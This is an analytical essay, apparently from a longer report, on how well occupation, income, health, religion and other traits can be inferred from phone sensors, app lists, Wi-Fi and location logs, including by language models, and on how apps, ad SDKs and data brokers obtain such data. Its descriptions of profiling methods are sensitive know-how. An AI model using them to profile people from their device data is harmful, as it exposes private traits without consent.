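The nearest thing to a test of predicting jobs for people the model has never seen is a competition described in *The Mobile Data Challenge* (Laurila, Gatica-Perez and colleagues, 2012). Nokia and two Swiss research institutes gave phones to 185 volunteers around Lake Geneva and logged data from the phones between October 2009 and March 2011. Two-thirds of the volunteers were between 22 and 33, and many knew each other. In one task, teams trained models on data from 80 people and guessed the gender, age group, marital status, job type and household size of 34 others, whose answers the organisers kept hidden.

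The organisers also made it much harder for a model to recognise people by place. They replaced coordinates with numbered places and scrambled Wi-Fi and Bluetooth addresses differently for each person, so a model couldn't tell that two volunteers worked in the same building. They removed these links between people because a model might have used them to infer the answers.

"Job type" is a misleading name, however. The task was to infer employment status, such as working full-time or not currently having a job, rather than an occupation such as nurse or programmer.

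Akter and Holder (2017), in *Using Graphical Features To Improve Demographic Prediction From Smart Phone Data*, compare results for predicting job type. Always guessing "full-time" would have been right 53.9% of the time. Four earlier teams had reached 40.3%, 50.0%, 78.0% and 83.3%, so two did worse than that guess. The comparison is only rough because the teams' test methods differed. At least three left out one person at a time, while Akter and Holder divided the people into ten groups and tested each group on a model trained on the other nine.

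Akter and Holder themselves scored 76.9% using only GPS positions. They looked up each position on a map and recorded which of 171 categories of place, such as schools or restaurants, a person had visited. They also recorded which of 7,430 direct moves between two categories the person had made. Each person became a single row of yes-or-no features, so nobody could appear in both the training and test data. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of 156 people, 84 of whom worked full-time.

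The score may still be inflated. With 7,601 features and so few people, Akter and Holder first selected the 200 features most informative about job type, narrowed these down further, and gave the remaining ones to the classifier. They don't say that they repeated the selection in each of the ten rounds. If they selected features only once, using everyone's data, the answers of the people tested influenced which features were chosen.

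The effect can be large. If all 7,601 features were coin flips, more than 200 of them would, by chance, agree with a two-way job label for at least 92 of the 156 people or disagree with it for at least 92. A classifier that combined those features would do well on these 156 people but no better than chance on anyone else. Real features aren't coin flips, and some of the moves surely do reflect work, but the scores rose with the number of features to choose from. Place categories alone gave 59.0%, eight people more than the baseline, and adding the moves gave 76.9%. Accuracy on new people could be anywhere between these two figures, or slightly outside them.

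### Eighteen professions in a phone company's records

*Estimating individual employment status using mobile phone network data* (Sundsøy, Bjelland and colleagues, 2016) covered far more people. A phone company in a low-income South Asian country surveyed households about the occupation of the head of household and matched the answers to six months of records for 76,000 subscribers. The records were the company's logs of calls, messages, cell towers and credit purchases. They contain no motion or noise readings, so this isn't passive sensing by the phone itself. The researchers computed 160 features, trained neural networks on 75% of the data and tested them on the remaining 25%, which makes this a large test on unseen people.

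The researchers trained 18 separate classifiers, one for each profession, to answer yes-or-no questions such as "student or not?". They report an average accuracy of 67.5%, ranging from 61.9% for skilled workers to 73.5% for clerks. This is less impressive than the same accuracy would be for a model that picked one profession out of 18. Tossing a coin would give 50% on each yes-or-no question, and for a rare profession, always answering "no" would be much more accurate than the neural network.

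The signals were often indirect. Clerks tended to stay within a small area, and retired people had narrower phones, because older handsets were smaller. Unemployed people made fewer calls overall but a larger share of them at night, when calls were cheap. The location of a person's most-used cell tower was one of the most useful features for many professions. The researchers suggest that it helped the model identify poor districts with high unemployment. If so, the model's predictions rely partly on someone's neighbourhood, and the coordinates would be useless in another country.

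### What the base rate does to a guess

The unemployment classifier had an accuracy of 70.4%. Its sensitivity, the share of unemployed people it flagged, was 67%. Its specificity, the share of everyone else it correctly left unflagged, was 70.4%. The base rate was 2.1%, meaning that about one person in fifty was unemployed. For 10,000 people this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
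| Unemployed | 141 | 69 | 210 |
| Not unemployed | 2,898 | 6,892 | 9,790 |
| Total | 3,039 | 6,961 | 10,000 |

Only 141 of the 3,039 flagged people are unemployed, which is 4.6%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

False positives make up most of the denominator here, because so many people could be flagged by mistake. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 98.6%.

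Sundsøy and colleagues' model finds 2.2 times as many unemployed people as random selection would. It flags 3,039 people, including 141 of the 210 who are unemployed, while flagging that many at random would find about 64. A flag raises the probability that someone is unemployed from 2.1% to 4.6%. The paper states that the model predicts unemployment 30 times better than random. Sundsøy and colleagues seem to have divided the sensitivity or the accuracy by the base rate, since 67 / 2.1 is about 32, but neither measures the same thing as the base rate.

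The many false flags come partly from how the researchers trained the classifier. They repeated the rare cases until both groups were equally large, which stops a network from always predicting "no" but also makes it predict unemployment as if it were far more common than it is. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags but miss more unemployed people. The flags are a poor basis for a decision about one person, but they may still be good enough for the researchers' main purpose, mapping where unemployment is high, because some errors average out over a district.

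### Another year or another country

The unseen people in a test normally come from the same place and period as the people in the training data. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on travel diaries that people in the Seattle area kept in 2017 and 2019, then tested them on diaries from 2023, after the pandemic had changed how people travelled. The models inferred age, gender, household income and number of children, but not occupation.

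Uğurel and colleagues began with simple features, such as the share of trips made by car or for shopping, then added more elaborate ones, such as how evenly people spread their trips over different activities and whom they travelled with. The added features generally helped less when the test data came from 2023 than when the researchers mixed data from all three years. The researchers suggest that some of these features capture patterns specific to one period. For occupation, remote work is an obvious possible cause, since a model trained on 2019 data could classify people as jobless because their phones stay at home on weekdays.

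Base rates also change. The share of people in households earning at least 100,000 dollars rose from 51.9% in the 2019 data to 58.8% in the 2023 data. A program that always guessed this bracket would therefore have been more accurate on the 2023 data.

The diaries also make the task easier than phone data would, because people wrote down the purpose of each trip, which a phone doesn't log. Uğurel and colleagues cite programs that infer purposes from location data with an F1 score of up to 76%, so a model using phone data would start with many wrong trip purposes.

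They warn that models that do well on one dataset can fail on another, especially between places with different layouts and social norms, and they leave a test in a second city to future work. None of the occupation studies tested a trained model in another country or on a dataset that others had collected either. WorkR's volunteers all lived in Australia, Nokia's around Lake Geneva, and Sundsøy and colleagues' subscribers in one South Asian country. A low step count might indicate a desk job in Melbourne but a job driving a rickshaw elsewhere.

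### What an outsider could expect

Large language models can get around the shortage of labelled volunteers by guessing from general knowledge, so every person they assess is one they haven't seen before. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned a week of movements into a text listing the places visited and the times, and asked two small language models to infer traits from it step by step. The better model chose the right one of four age groups 44% of the time (random guessing would give 25%), of six income brackets 29% of the time (17%), and of five education levels 25% of the time (20%). The 6,000 people came from a synthetic dataset, although the abstract calls the data real-world, and occupation wasn't among the traits.

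Today's best models are much stronger than those two, so higher scores are possible. But better reasoning can't recover information that the logs don't contain. *SensorPersona* tested two earlier language-model systems on months of phone data, and they recovered only about 25% of the traits that people had reported about themselves. Its own system did better, with the help of speech and the names of nearby places, but the paper doesn't report how often it got an occupation right.

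No published test measures how accurately an outsider could sort strangers into six occupation groups from sensor logs, but the other studies allow a rough estimate. On new people, the autism classifier kept half of its lead over guessing, and the age classifier in *One Small Step for a Man* kept a little more than half. If WorkR also kept half of its 60-point lead over the majority baseline, it would be right about 61% of the time. It would probably do worse, because its 46 volunteers were spread over six groups, some with very few people. For new people in the same city with a similar mix of jobs, 40 to 60% seems a reasonable guess, against a baseline of 31%. In another country, accuracy could easily fall to the baseline or below.

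More volunteers would help, but Sundsøy and colleagues had 76,000 people and their yes-or-no classifiers still averaged only 67.5% accuracy. Picking out a rare occupation is harder. If one person in fifty is a nurse, and a classifier for nurses is as good as the one for unemployment, more than 95% of the people it flags won't be nurses.

An outsider who has a phone's precise coordinates may not need a classifier to infer its owner's occupation. A phone that is in a fire station five nights a week probably belongs to a firefighter, and a map is enough to work that out. This method depends on the workplace having one main occupation, so it can't distinguish a surgeon from a cleaner in a hospital.

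## What else about a person can the same data reveal?

A location log that shows a firefighter at a fire station also shows where that person sleeps on nights off, and may show a weekly hour at a church or a physiotherapy clinic. Researchers have tried to infer many traits besides occupation from phones. *A Survey of Privacy Vulnerabilities* (2021) covers work on demographics, health, body features and everyday activities. The evidence for some of these traits is better than for occupation, because researchers have tested the inferences on thousands of people outside the training data. Other traits can be read directly from the logs without a classifier.

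### Motion

How people walk depends on their height, weight, age and health, and an accelerometer records the rhythm and force of each step. In *One Small Step for a Man*, Riaz, Vögele and colleagues used these recordings to infer gender from a single step. They strapped their sensors to the chest, lower back, right wrist and left ankle, but a phone swinging in a handbag gives a much messier signal. Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) inferred gender, age and education from wearable devices' step counts alone.

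The Weizenbaum Institute's *Privacy Implications of Accelerometer Data* (2019) gives a much longer list, summarising a review of experiments, commercial products and patents. The reviewers conclude that accelerometer data alone may be enough to work out a phone owner's location, activities, health, body features, gender, age, personality and mood, and even to reconstruct typed passwords. They wanted to correct the belief, common among researchers, that the accelerometer is harmless. That belief had led phone makers to give apps the readings without asking the owner. The list doesn't show how often any of these possible inferences would be right about a stranger, and a patent needn't include an accuracy figure.

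*Automatic Stress Detection in Working Environments from Smartphones' Accelerometer Data* (Garcia-Ceja, Osmani and Mayora, 2015) is one of the better studies of what motion data can reveal. The researchers used the accelerometer to infer how stressed people felt at work. They chose it partly because they believed it raises fewer privacy concerns than location, video or sound, which is the belief the reviewers criticise. Thirty employees of two organisations in northern Italy carried phones for eight weeks and rated their stress three times each working day. The researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high, and computed 102 features from the two hours of motion data before each rating, including how irregular the movements were.

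Models trained on a person's own earlier stress ratings predicted their stress level correctly up to 71% of the time, and models trained on data from similar colleagues reached 60%. Always guessing "low", the most common rating (667 of 1,517), would have been right 44% of the time.

For the individual models, 44% is too easy a baseline, because such a model can learn its owner's usual answer. If someone reports low stress on 70% of occasions, always guessing "low" for that person is right 70% of the time. Across all the ratings, guessing each person's usual answer would be right at least 44% of the time, and probably a good deal more. The 60% is therefore a better guide to what an employer could learn about staff who never filled in a questionnaire, although the training data came from the same two organisations. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues also cite a study of 35 people that used heart rate,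 sound, location and calls as well as motion, and reached 61% with individual models and 53% with a general one.

### Apps and screen use

The apps on a phone often reveal something about its owner directly, since people install a period tracker or a dating app for an obvious reason. In *You Are What Apps You Use*, Malmi and Weber (2016) tested how much the whole list reveals. Their data covered 3,760 Android users in the United States, recruited by a market research company to resemble the general population. For each user, they had only the names of the apps used at least once in a month, 83 on average.

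The researchers reduced each trait to two categories and balanced the groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested each tenth of the sample on a model trained on the other nine tenths. Because each person supplied only one row of data, every model was tested on people it had not seen. The sample was far larger than in any of the phone-sensor studies of occupation.

| Trait | Categories | Accuracy |
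|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male or female | 82.3% |
| Age | 18–32, or 33 and over | 77.1% |
| Race | White or non-white | 72.7% |
| Marital status | Married or single | 72.5% |
| Children in the household | None, or at least one | 63.5% |
| Household income | Up to 40,000 dollars, or more | 60.3% |

The best method was logistic regression, which gives each app a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the apps a person uses, and converts the total s into a probability:

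probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the model's prediction of whether a user was male, the sports app ESPN had a weight of 0.81, Tinder 0.63 and Pinterest −1.03. If these were the only apps that counted, someone who used ESPN and Tinder would have a total of 1.44 and an 81% probability of being a man. Adding Pinterest would lower the total to 0.41 and the probability to 60%. Weak evidence from dozens of apps can add up to a confident prediction. For half of the users, the model could predict gender with 97% accuracy.

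Rare apps contributed a lot to the predictions. When Malmi and Weber replaced app names with the number of apps in each of 48 categories, accuracy for gender fell to 74.6%. WorkR, the occupation classifier, also used app categories, so it may have missed much of the information about people's jobs that app names could have provided.

Accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for people who used 100 apps than for people who used 20, but it fell for those who used more than 150. Malmi and Weber found the drop surprising. Perhaps people who use that many apps in a month try things they have no lasting interest in, or lend their phones to their children.

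Income was the hardest trait to infer. Its score was ten points above a coin toss, which would be of little use for judging one person. The predictive apps were plausible, with Fitbit and LinkedIn suggesting a higher income and an app called Job Search suggesting a lower one. Having Job Search is also a sign that someone may be out of work or hoping to leave an employer.

Malmi and Weber's list of informative apps also points to religion and sexual orientation, which they didn't test. Gospel Library, which the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints publishes, was one sign of being married, and Grindr, a dating app for gay men, was one sign of being male. Anyone who sees either app on a person's phone can guess that person's religion or sexual orientation without a model. The guess will usually be right, though some people install an app out of curiosity or for work.

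The way people handle the screen may also reveal their gender and age. In *Inferring user profile attributes from multidimensional mobile phone sensory data*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2019) analyzed 84 people's app use, along with sensor readings from when they unlocked their phones or played games. They report a precision of 91.7% for gender and a typical error of 4.4 years for age. The age result would be impressive if the owners ranged from 18 to 80, but if they were all students in their early twenties, guessing the average age for everyone would be more accurate.

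Health traits need a different baseline again, because age and education already predict many illnesses. In *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing*, a model given only such demographic details beat random guessing, and adding them to the phone data improved the results. The phone data should therefore be judged by how much they improve on demographics alone. The participants with cognitive impairment had about two more years of education than the others. In the general population, people with dementia tend to have less education, so a model that learned the study's pattern could do worse elsewhere.

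### Wi-Fi and Bluetooth surroundings

Two phones that keep detecting the same access points at the same times probably belong to people who know each other. In *Inferring Demographics and Social Networks of Mobile Device Users on Campus* (2017), Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this on about 52,000 devices at two university campuses. Every five minutes for 74 days, they recorded which devices were connected to each access point. These records came from the network, but a phone's own Wi-Fi log contains much the same information about its owner.

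The difficulty is that strangers also coincide, especially at a library entrance. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how often two devices arrived together with how often chance would bring them together:

closeness = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) ]

Here p(i) is device i's share of all logins at an access point, and p(i, j) is the pair's share of all joint arrivals there. If two students each account for 2% of the logins in a seminar room, the pair should make up about 0.04% of the joint arrivals by chance. If it makes up 1%, the ratio is 25 and its natural logarithm is 3.2. If it makes up exactly 0.04%, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero, so the joint arrivals add nothing to the total. The researchers did the same for leaving together and for time spent in the same place, then added the results across all access points.

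The researchers listed the ten devices closest to each undergraduate's device. On one campus 61% of these belonged to classmates, and on the other 84%. A class had about 15 students out of more than 11,000 undergraduates, so devices picked at random would almost never belong to a classmate. But classmates are easy to find because they share a timetable. The researchers also looked for pairs of people who had used their network logins on the same device, which is a better sign of trust. Such pairs made up 25% of the ten closest on the first campus and 16% on the second.

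Relationships can reveal other traits because friends tend to be alike. On the first campus, 81% of the pairs who shared a device were of the same gender, compared with about 59% expected for random pairs. On the second, the figures were 96% and about 64%. A person can therefore become easier to profile when friends disclose their own traits, even if that person discloses nothing.

Wang and colleagues also inferred gender and whether someone was an undergraduate, a graduate student or a faculty member, without knowing what any of the rooms were for. Their average recall for gender was 69% and 72%, compared with 50% for a fixed guess. For the three roles, which are the closest thing here to an occupation, it was 66% and 60%, compared with 33% for a fixed guess.

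These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on people who aren't in the training data. The researchers split the data by device, and nearly 40% of the accounts appeared on more than one device. A lecturer's phone could therefore be in the training data while the same lecturer's tablet was in the test data. The method also links devices that move together and makes their profiles more similar, so it could partly copy a person's traits from one device to the other.

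Phone apps can supply similar information. *Implications of smartphone user privacy leakage* describes a one-month study with about 190 popular Android apps, and concludes that an advertiser could infer 90% of users' social relationships from the data the apps sent. That figure is the share of real relationships found, and an advertiser would also need to know how many of the inferred relationships were false.

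The names of networks and devices can reveal more than any pattern. *SensorPersona*, which profiles people with a language model, passes Wi-Fi names to the model unaltered. Many churches, mosques and clinics name their guest network after themselves. A Bluetooth scan can also pick up a hearing aid or a glucose monitor, and if the same device is in range all day, it probably belongs to the person carrying the phone.

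### Location

The place where a phone spends most nights is usually its owner's home, and the place where it spends most weekday hours is often a workplace. A map then gives the addresses. The same method can reveal visits to clinics and places of worship, and companies have sold the data needed to do this. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the data company Gravy Analytics. According to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, the company's location data covered roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship.

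A single visit is often ambiguous. *SensorPersona* uses Google Maps to list notable places within 100 metres of the phone, which on a busy street could include a clinic, a mosque and a dozen shops. Repeated visits and their timing narrow the possibilities. A phone that spends four hours near a dialysis unit three times a week may well belong to a patient, but a part-time nurse could leave the same record. An analyst who already knows the owner's job can tell the two apart more easily.

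Age and income don't have an address, so models have to infer them from the general pattern of movement. In the Seattle area, people with higher incomes drive more and men cycle more than women, but Uğurel and colleagues describe such links as often weak, noisy and dependent on context. One of their features measures how evenly people spread their trips over different kinds of journey, such as home to work or school to shop:

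H = −Σ (xᵢ / T) log₂ (xᵢ / T)

where xᵢ is the number of trips of kind i and T is the total. Someone who makes five trips to work and five trips home scores 1. Someone who divides 16 trips evenly among eight kinds of journey scores 3. A parent who fits school, shopping and sports clubs around a job will tend to score higher than a person who only commutes.

Uğurel and colleagues also found that one neural network trained to infer several traits at once did better than separate networks, particularly when it had few people to learn from. This is probably because the traits are related. For example, the adults in a household with three children are unlikely to be in their eighties. The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities matched how often they were right. With some of the added features, the models were right more often than their probabilities implied. Anyone who acts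 only on high-probability guesses will pick the wrong cases if the probabilities are inaccurate.

Location can also be used to infer stress. To keep exact locations from the company running the language model, *From Coordinates to Context* (2025) replaces coordinates with general types of place before the model sorts them into categories. Even with less detailed data, it improves on the best earlier GPS-only method by 6%. The change makes it harder to tell whose data they are, but it doesn't stop anyone from guessing how the person feels.

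### Language models and the missing labels

Anyone can guess some traits from an app's name or a map. To infer others, these methods need training data from people who have stated the trait. A large language model can infer traits without such data because its training text already contains a great deal about who goes to golf clubs, food banks and primary schools. Someone only has to describe the log in words and ask the model about the person.

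HiCoTraj, a system by Xie and colleagues, uses a language model to guess a person's age, income and education from a week of movements. The program writes one line for each visit, with the place name, times and type of activity, and adds totals for the week. The language model first lists facts from this record, such as which places the person visited and when, and then describes the lifestyle they suggest. Finally, to estimate income, it rates five signs from 1 to 10: how expensive the places are, how wealthy the neighbourhoods are, and what the person's leisure, shopping and transport suggest. It picks one of six income brackets and gives its reasons, a confidence score and some alternatives.

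The better of Xie and colleagues' two models predicted people's income bracket with 29% accuracy. That beats random guessing, but they don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common bracket. If three in ten people were in that bracket, always guessing it would do just as well. The model's F1 score, averaged over the brackets, was only 13%, so it must have done very badly on some of them. A conventional model trained on labelled people from the same dataset was right about half the time or more for each of the three traits.

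The step-by-step reasoning contributed almost nothing to the income score. Leaving out either of the first two steps lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The results are weak evidence about what real phone data would reveal. The language models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the simulated people's movements reflected their incomes only as much as the simulation's designers had built in. Real people might be easier or harder to classify.

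Language models can also infer traits that nobody specified in advance, which may matter more than the missing labels. A classifier can only choose among preset categories, whereas *SensorPersona* asks the language model for any lasting trait that the data support. It first converts each data stream into text describing what the owner says and in what tone of voice, what kind of movement the phone detects, and which places are nearby. The language model looks for patterns within single episodes and then across weeks, and stores the episodes that support each conclusion. The aim is to infer, for example, that someone prefers lifts to stairs because of physical discomfort.

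This also makes errors harder to count. The researchers report up to 31.4% higher recall than earlier systems, where recall is the share of people's self-reported traits that the system found. They also say it identified traits that participants had not recognised in themselves. Some of these may be real discoveries, but plausible mistakes would be hard to tell apart from them.

### Priva-See: contacts, calendars and photos

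*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* reports the largest of these language-model tests on real people. The researchers paid 465 adults in the United States to install an app they had built, Priva-See, which asked for access to contacts, photos, calendar events, reminders (on iPhones) and the phone's current location. This goes well beyond passive sensing, since people write their own calendar entries and take their own photos. The only passive sensor reading was the phone's location at a single moment.

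The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts and as many calendar entries and reminders, but only ten photos. It prioritised photos that looked revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". Two open models from Meta's Llama family generated inferences, and a further step selected those most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Each participant then judged five of the selected inferences.

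Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, another 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The most common topics were location (24.7%), financial status (17.4%) and relationships (11.3%). Employment accounted for 9.6% (roughly 220 inferences), medical conditions for 8.5% and religion for 4.5%. In one case, the model inferred that someone was probably a Latter-day Saint from a term in the organisation names saved with their contacts. In another, it predicted someone's political views from how their neighbourhood had voted.

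The ratings are hard to interpret because they have no baseline. One inference described the participant as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably dependents, which fits millions of Americans. Others were as specific as an insurance policy number. To check how often people accept inferences just because they are vague, the researchers could have shown participants some inferences about someone else and counted how many they rated accurate. If they rated a third of those accurate, the 48.8% would be much less impressive.

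The researchers compare their result with an earlier finding that major data brokers placed people in the right age and gender groups 24.4% of the time. The comparison doesn't show that Priva-See is twice as accurate as a broker, because Priva-See could choose what to guess about each person and drop its weaker guesses.

The researchers also call their figures a lower bound on what a large company could achieve. This is plausible, because they used older models, ten photos per person and a limit of about three minutes of computing. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes like misreading an acronym. But a third of the errors that participants explained were wrong assumptions about income, for example because someone on a low wage lived in an expensive area. Better reasoning can't correct these errors if the data don't show what the person earns. Such errors may have been unusually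 common in this study, because 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population.

In another 12% of the errors, the inference was true of someone other than the participant. For example, the model treated a picture of a participant's daughter with a horse as evidence that the participant rode or owned one. The model also made some inferences about other people, including partners and children who had never installed the app.

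### What people think when they see the guesses

The same participants said how comfortable they were giving apps access to their data before and after using Priva-See. Comfort fell for all four types of data the researchers asked about, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. In a final question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they wouldn't, and 13 people said they would now be happier to share.

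The researchers didn't check whether people acted on these stated intentions, and they acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the study called for it. The study also had no comparison group that used a harmless app and answered the same questions twice. However, about half of the eligible people declined to take part, and those who agreed to hand over their contacts and photos may have been less worried than average. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is uncertain.

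Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant whose income the model had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. Others were pleased to seem richer or more successful than they were. When participants disliked an accurate inference, they usually said that the subject was private.

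Two participants reacted differently to the use of data about their employment. One didn't consider an inference about their work sector private, since most people already knew it. The other, whose job involved confidentiality agreements and sensitive client information, found it very invasive for an AI to draw on data from work. A general rule about employment data would suit only one of them.

Few people can predict what a model can infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people short texts and asked which of eight traits, including occupation, a language model could work out from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance, and their attempts to hide a trait by rewriting the text succeeded 28% of the time. Sensor logs are probably even harder to judge, because people can read a text before they send it, but hardly anyone has seen their own accelerometer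 data.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from the users' own conversations. The participants were more curious than upset, though most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They generally accepted that the chatbot's provider would make and use such inferences, even if they said they cared a lot about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using them.

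## Who can obtain these data?

Outsiders mostly get a phone's sensor readings through apps that the owner installed and other companies' code inside those apps, since they can't read the sensors directly. Mobile operators, employers and researchers hold logs of their own, and hackers can steal any of them.

### What an app can read

Android and iOS, the iPhone's operating system, control which readings an app receives. For some data, the owner must first agree to a prompt.

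| Stream | Android 17 | iPhone (since iOS 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, rotation, magnetic field | No prompt; up to 200 readings a second | No prompt; usually about 100 readings a second |
| Air pressure | No prompt | Prompt |
| Steps | Prompt | Prompt |
| Noise | Prompt for the microphone | Prompt for the microphone |
| Nearby Bluetooth devices | Prompt | Prompt |
| Nearby Wi-Fi access points | Prompt for precise location; four scans in two minutes, far fewer in the background | Not available to ordinary apps |
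| Location | Prompt; precise or approximate | Prompt; precise or approximate |
| Use of other apps | Owner must turn on access in the settings | Not available to ordinary apps |

Android's limit on motion readings drops to about 50 a second if an app uses a direct channel to the sensor, according to Android Developers. A developer can lift the limit just by declaring a special permission, so the phone's owner sees no prompt. These limits make it harder to recover speech from the vibrations it causes in a phone, but they hardly affect occupation inference, because i-Log and the project behind WorkR took no more than 50 readings a second. Android's ban on collecting motion data in the background without showing a standing notice is a bigger obstacle, because a game normally gets motion readings only while someone is playing it. Android Developers lists no change to motion-sensor access in Android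 17, the 2026 version.

Android apps need the owner's permission to scan for Bluetooth devices. They used to request the location permission, but apps written for Android 12 or later request a separate scanning permission instead, according to *How to Perform a BLE Scan on Android*, a guide by the engineering firm Punch Through. Android Developers' *Bluetooth permissions* explains that an app also needs permission for precise location only if it uses the scans to work out where the phone is. Developers can declare that their app never does this. An app can therefore count the devices around its owner, as WorkR did, without asking for location.

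Google has changed location access more. Clifford and Rulhania (2026), in *Redefining Location Privacy*, describe a button that gives an app the precise location for one session when the owner taps it. An indicator now appears whenever a non-system app reads the location, and tapping it shows which apps did so recently. Android used to calculate approximate locations using a fixed grid of squares two kilometres wide. In the countryside, a square that size might contain only a handful of people, so the area now grows where fewer people live. According to Android Authority, the finished release of Android 17 includes all of these features.

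### Permission for a reading is not permission for an inference

Android's permission prompt shows which resource an app is requesting, but not why. Apple requires developers to give a reason and rejects apps without one, as *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* explains. Both companies also require developers to declare what data they collect and share, but neither can check what happens on a developer's servers.

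An inference is calculated after the data are collected, often on another computer and with other data. A weather app can use a phone's coordinates to fetch a forecast. The company behind it can use the same coordinates to guess that the owner works at a hospital, and the operating system can't distinguish the two uses. The owner can't know in advance which other records the company will add or what next year's models will be able to infer. For motion data, the owner doesn't even see a permission prompt that might lead them to consider what could be inferred.

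*Privacy Leakage* recommends that phones keep warning people about what apps could infer from their data. Such warnings would probably help with obvious inferences, such as working out someone's workplace from their location, but they could not list everything that a language model might guess.

### Other companies' code inside the app

Many apps contain an SDK (software development kit), ready-made code from another company, often for advertising. An SDK runs as part of the app and has the same permissions. If someone lets a speedometer app read their location, every SDK in the app can read it too. Android 17's new location indicator names the app but doesn't show which company's code used the location.

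Working for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Cohen and Budington (2026, *Developers*) read the public documentation of dozens of widely used Android advertising SDKs. They singled out four that collect location by default whenever the app has permission. Developers can turn this off in at least some of them, but EFF cites several studies showing that developers tend to keep default settings. Developers also have a financial reason to leave location collection on, because location raises the price of advertising space.

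| SDK | Reach claimed by its company | What EFF found |
|---|---|---|
| InMobi | Over 2 billion users | Recommends that developers request precise location, even if the app may not need it |
| BidMachine | Over 600 million users | Sent precise coordinates, although its documentation denied collecting them |
| Verve's HyBid | Over 1.5 billion users | Rounds coordinates to two decimal places |
| Huawei's Petal Ads | More than 85,000 apps | Mentions the setting that turns location off only at the end of a separate guide |

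The evidence is strongest for BidMachine. EFF recorded the network traffic of two apps, QR Scanner (more than 50 million downloads) and GPS Speedometer (more than 10 million), and found precise coordinates in the data they sent to a BidMachine address. Neither app asked for consent to share location with advertisers or listed location as shared data in Google's app store. After EFF contacted BidMachine, the company corrected its documentation but kept the default. It told EFF that the apps' publishers are responsible for permission and consent.

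For the other three, EFF relied mainly on documentation, which can be wrong in either direction, as BidMachine's case shows. Verve's code is public, so EFF could confirm the company's statement that it uses only network-based location and rounds it. The rounded position can still place someone within an area of about 1.3 square kilometres, compared with about three for Android's approximate location. That area is too large to identify a workplace in a city centre, but it may be small enough in a village with one factory.

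Wi-Fi and Bluetooth scans give SDKs another way to locate a phone. Access points and the small Bluetooth transmitters in shops and stadiums stay in one place, so a company with a list of their positions can use a scan to work out where the phone is. InMobi encourages developers to request access to Wi-Fi information as well. In 2016 it settled FTC charges that it had used Wi-Fi data to track people who had refused location access. Android has since begun requiring location permission for the same Wi-Fi data. Apps written for Android 17 also need permission to contact other devices on the local network, such as printers and televisions.

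### An advertising auction, step by step

Apps sell much of their advertising space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction for each ad. Suppose the nurse from the first example opens a free puzzle game during her break at 14:45.

1. The game has space for an ad, so an SDK inside it assembles a bid request describing the space, the phone and its owner.
2. The SDK sends the request to an ad exchange, the company that runs the auction.
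3. The exchange copies it to bidding companies that act for advertisers.
4. Each bidder looks up what it already knows about the phone and offers a price, or ignores the request.
5. The exchange picks a winner, usually the highest bidder, and the game shows that bidder's ad.

All of this takes a fraction of a second. Most exchanges use a format called OpenRTB or a similar one. A request from the nurse's phone might contain the following.

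| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| App | Name of the game and its code in the app store |
| Advertising ID | A code for the phone that is the same in every app |
| Location | Latitude, longitude and estimated error |
| Connection | IP address, mobile operator, Wi-Fi or mobile data |
| Device | Make, model, system version, language |
| Ad space | Size, position on the screen, lowest acceptable price |

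Losing bidders also receive this information. According to EFF, an exchange can send a request to thousands of potential advertisers, and data brokers have joined auctions to collect the contents of these requests. The FTC also said that bidders can see and collect the data, in its complaint against another broker, Mobilewalla, quoted by National Law Review.

A single request shows only that someone played a game at a hospital. But if the nurse plays on most of her breaks and again at home, a broker soon has dozens of location points under the same advertising ID. The broker can then tell where she works and lives, but not what her job is.

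Phone owners can limit this by withholding their advertising ID. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission to read the ID, and an app that is refused receives a string of zeros. Android owners can delete theirs. The ad request still contains an IP address, which may stay the same for weeks on a home connection.

### Gravy Analytics

The FTC's December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc.*, gives the most detailed account of what one such company, the Virginia data broker Gravy Analytics, collects and sells. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but many draw on Gravy's own marketing and documents.

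Gravy bought location records from suppliers rather than collecting them from phones itself. The suppliers got them from apps, advertising auctions or other suppliers. Gravy claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones. Each signal included coordinates, a time and an advertising ID, and customers could also receive the IP address. Gravy's subsidiary, Venntel, sold the data to public-sector customers, such as government contractors, along with the name of the app each signal came from.

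Gravy's 17 billion daily signals from a billion phones average 17 per phone, or about one every 85 minutes, while i-Log records location once a minute. The number probably varies widely between phones, since someone who plays ad-funded games all evening would produce far more signals than someone who rarely opens an app. Seventeen points a day are plenty for finding a home and a regular workplace, but too few to reconstruct what someone does during a shift.

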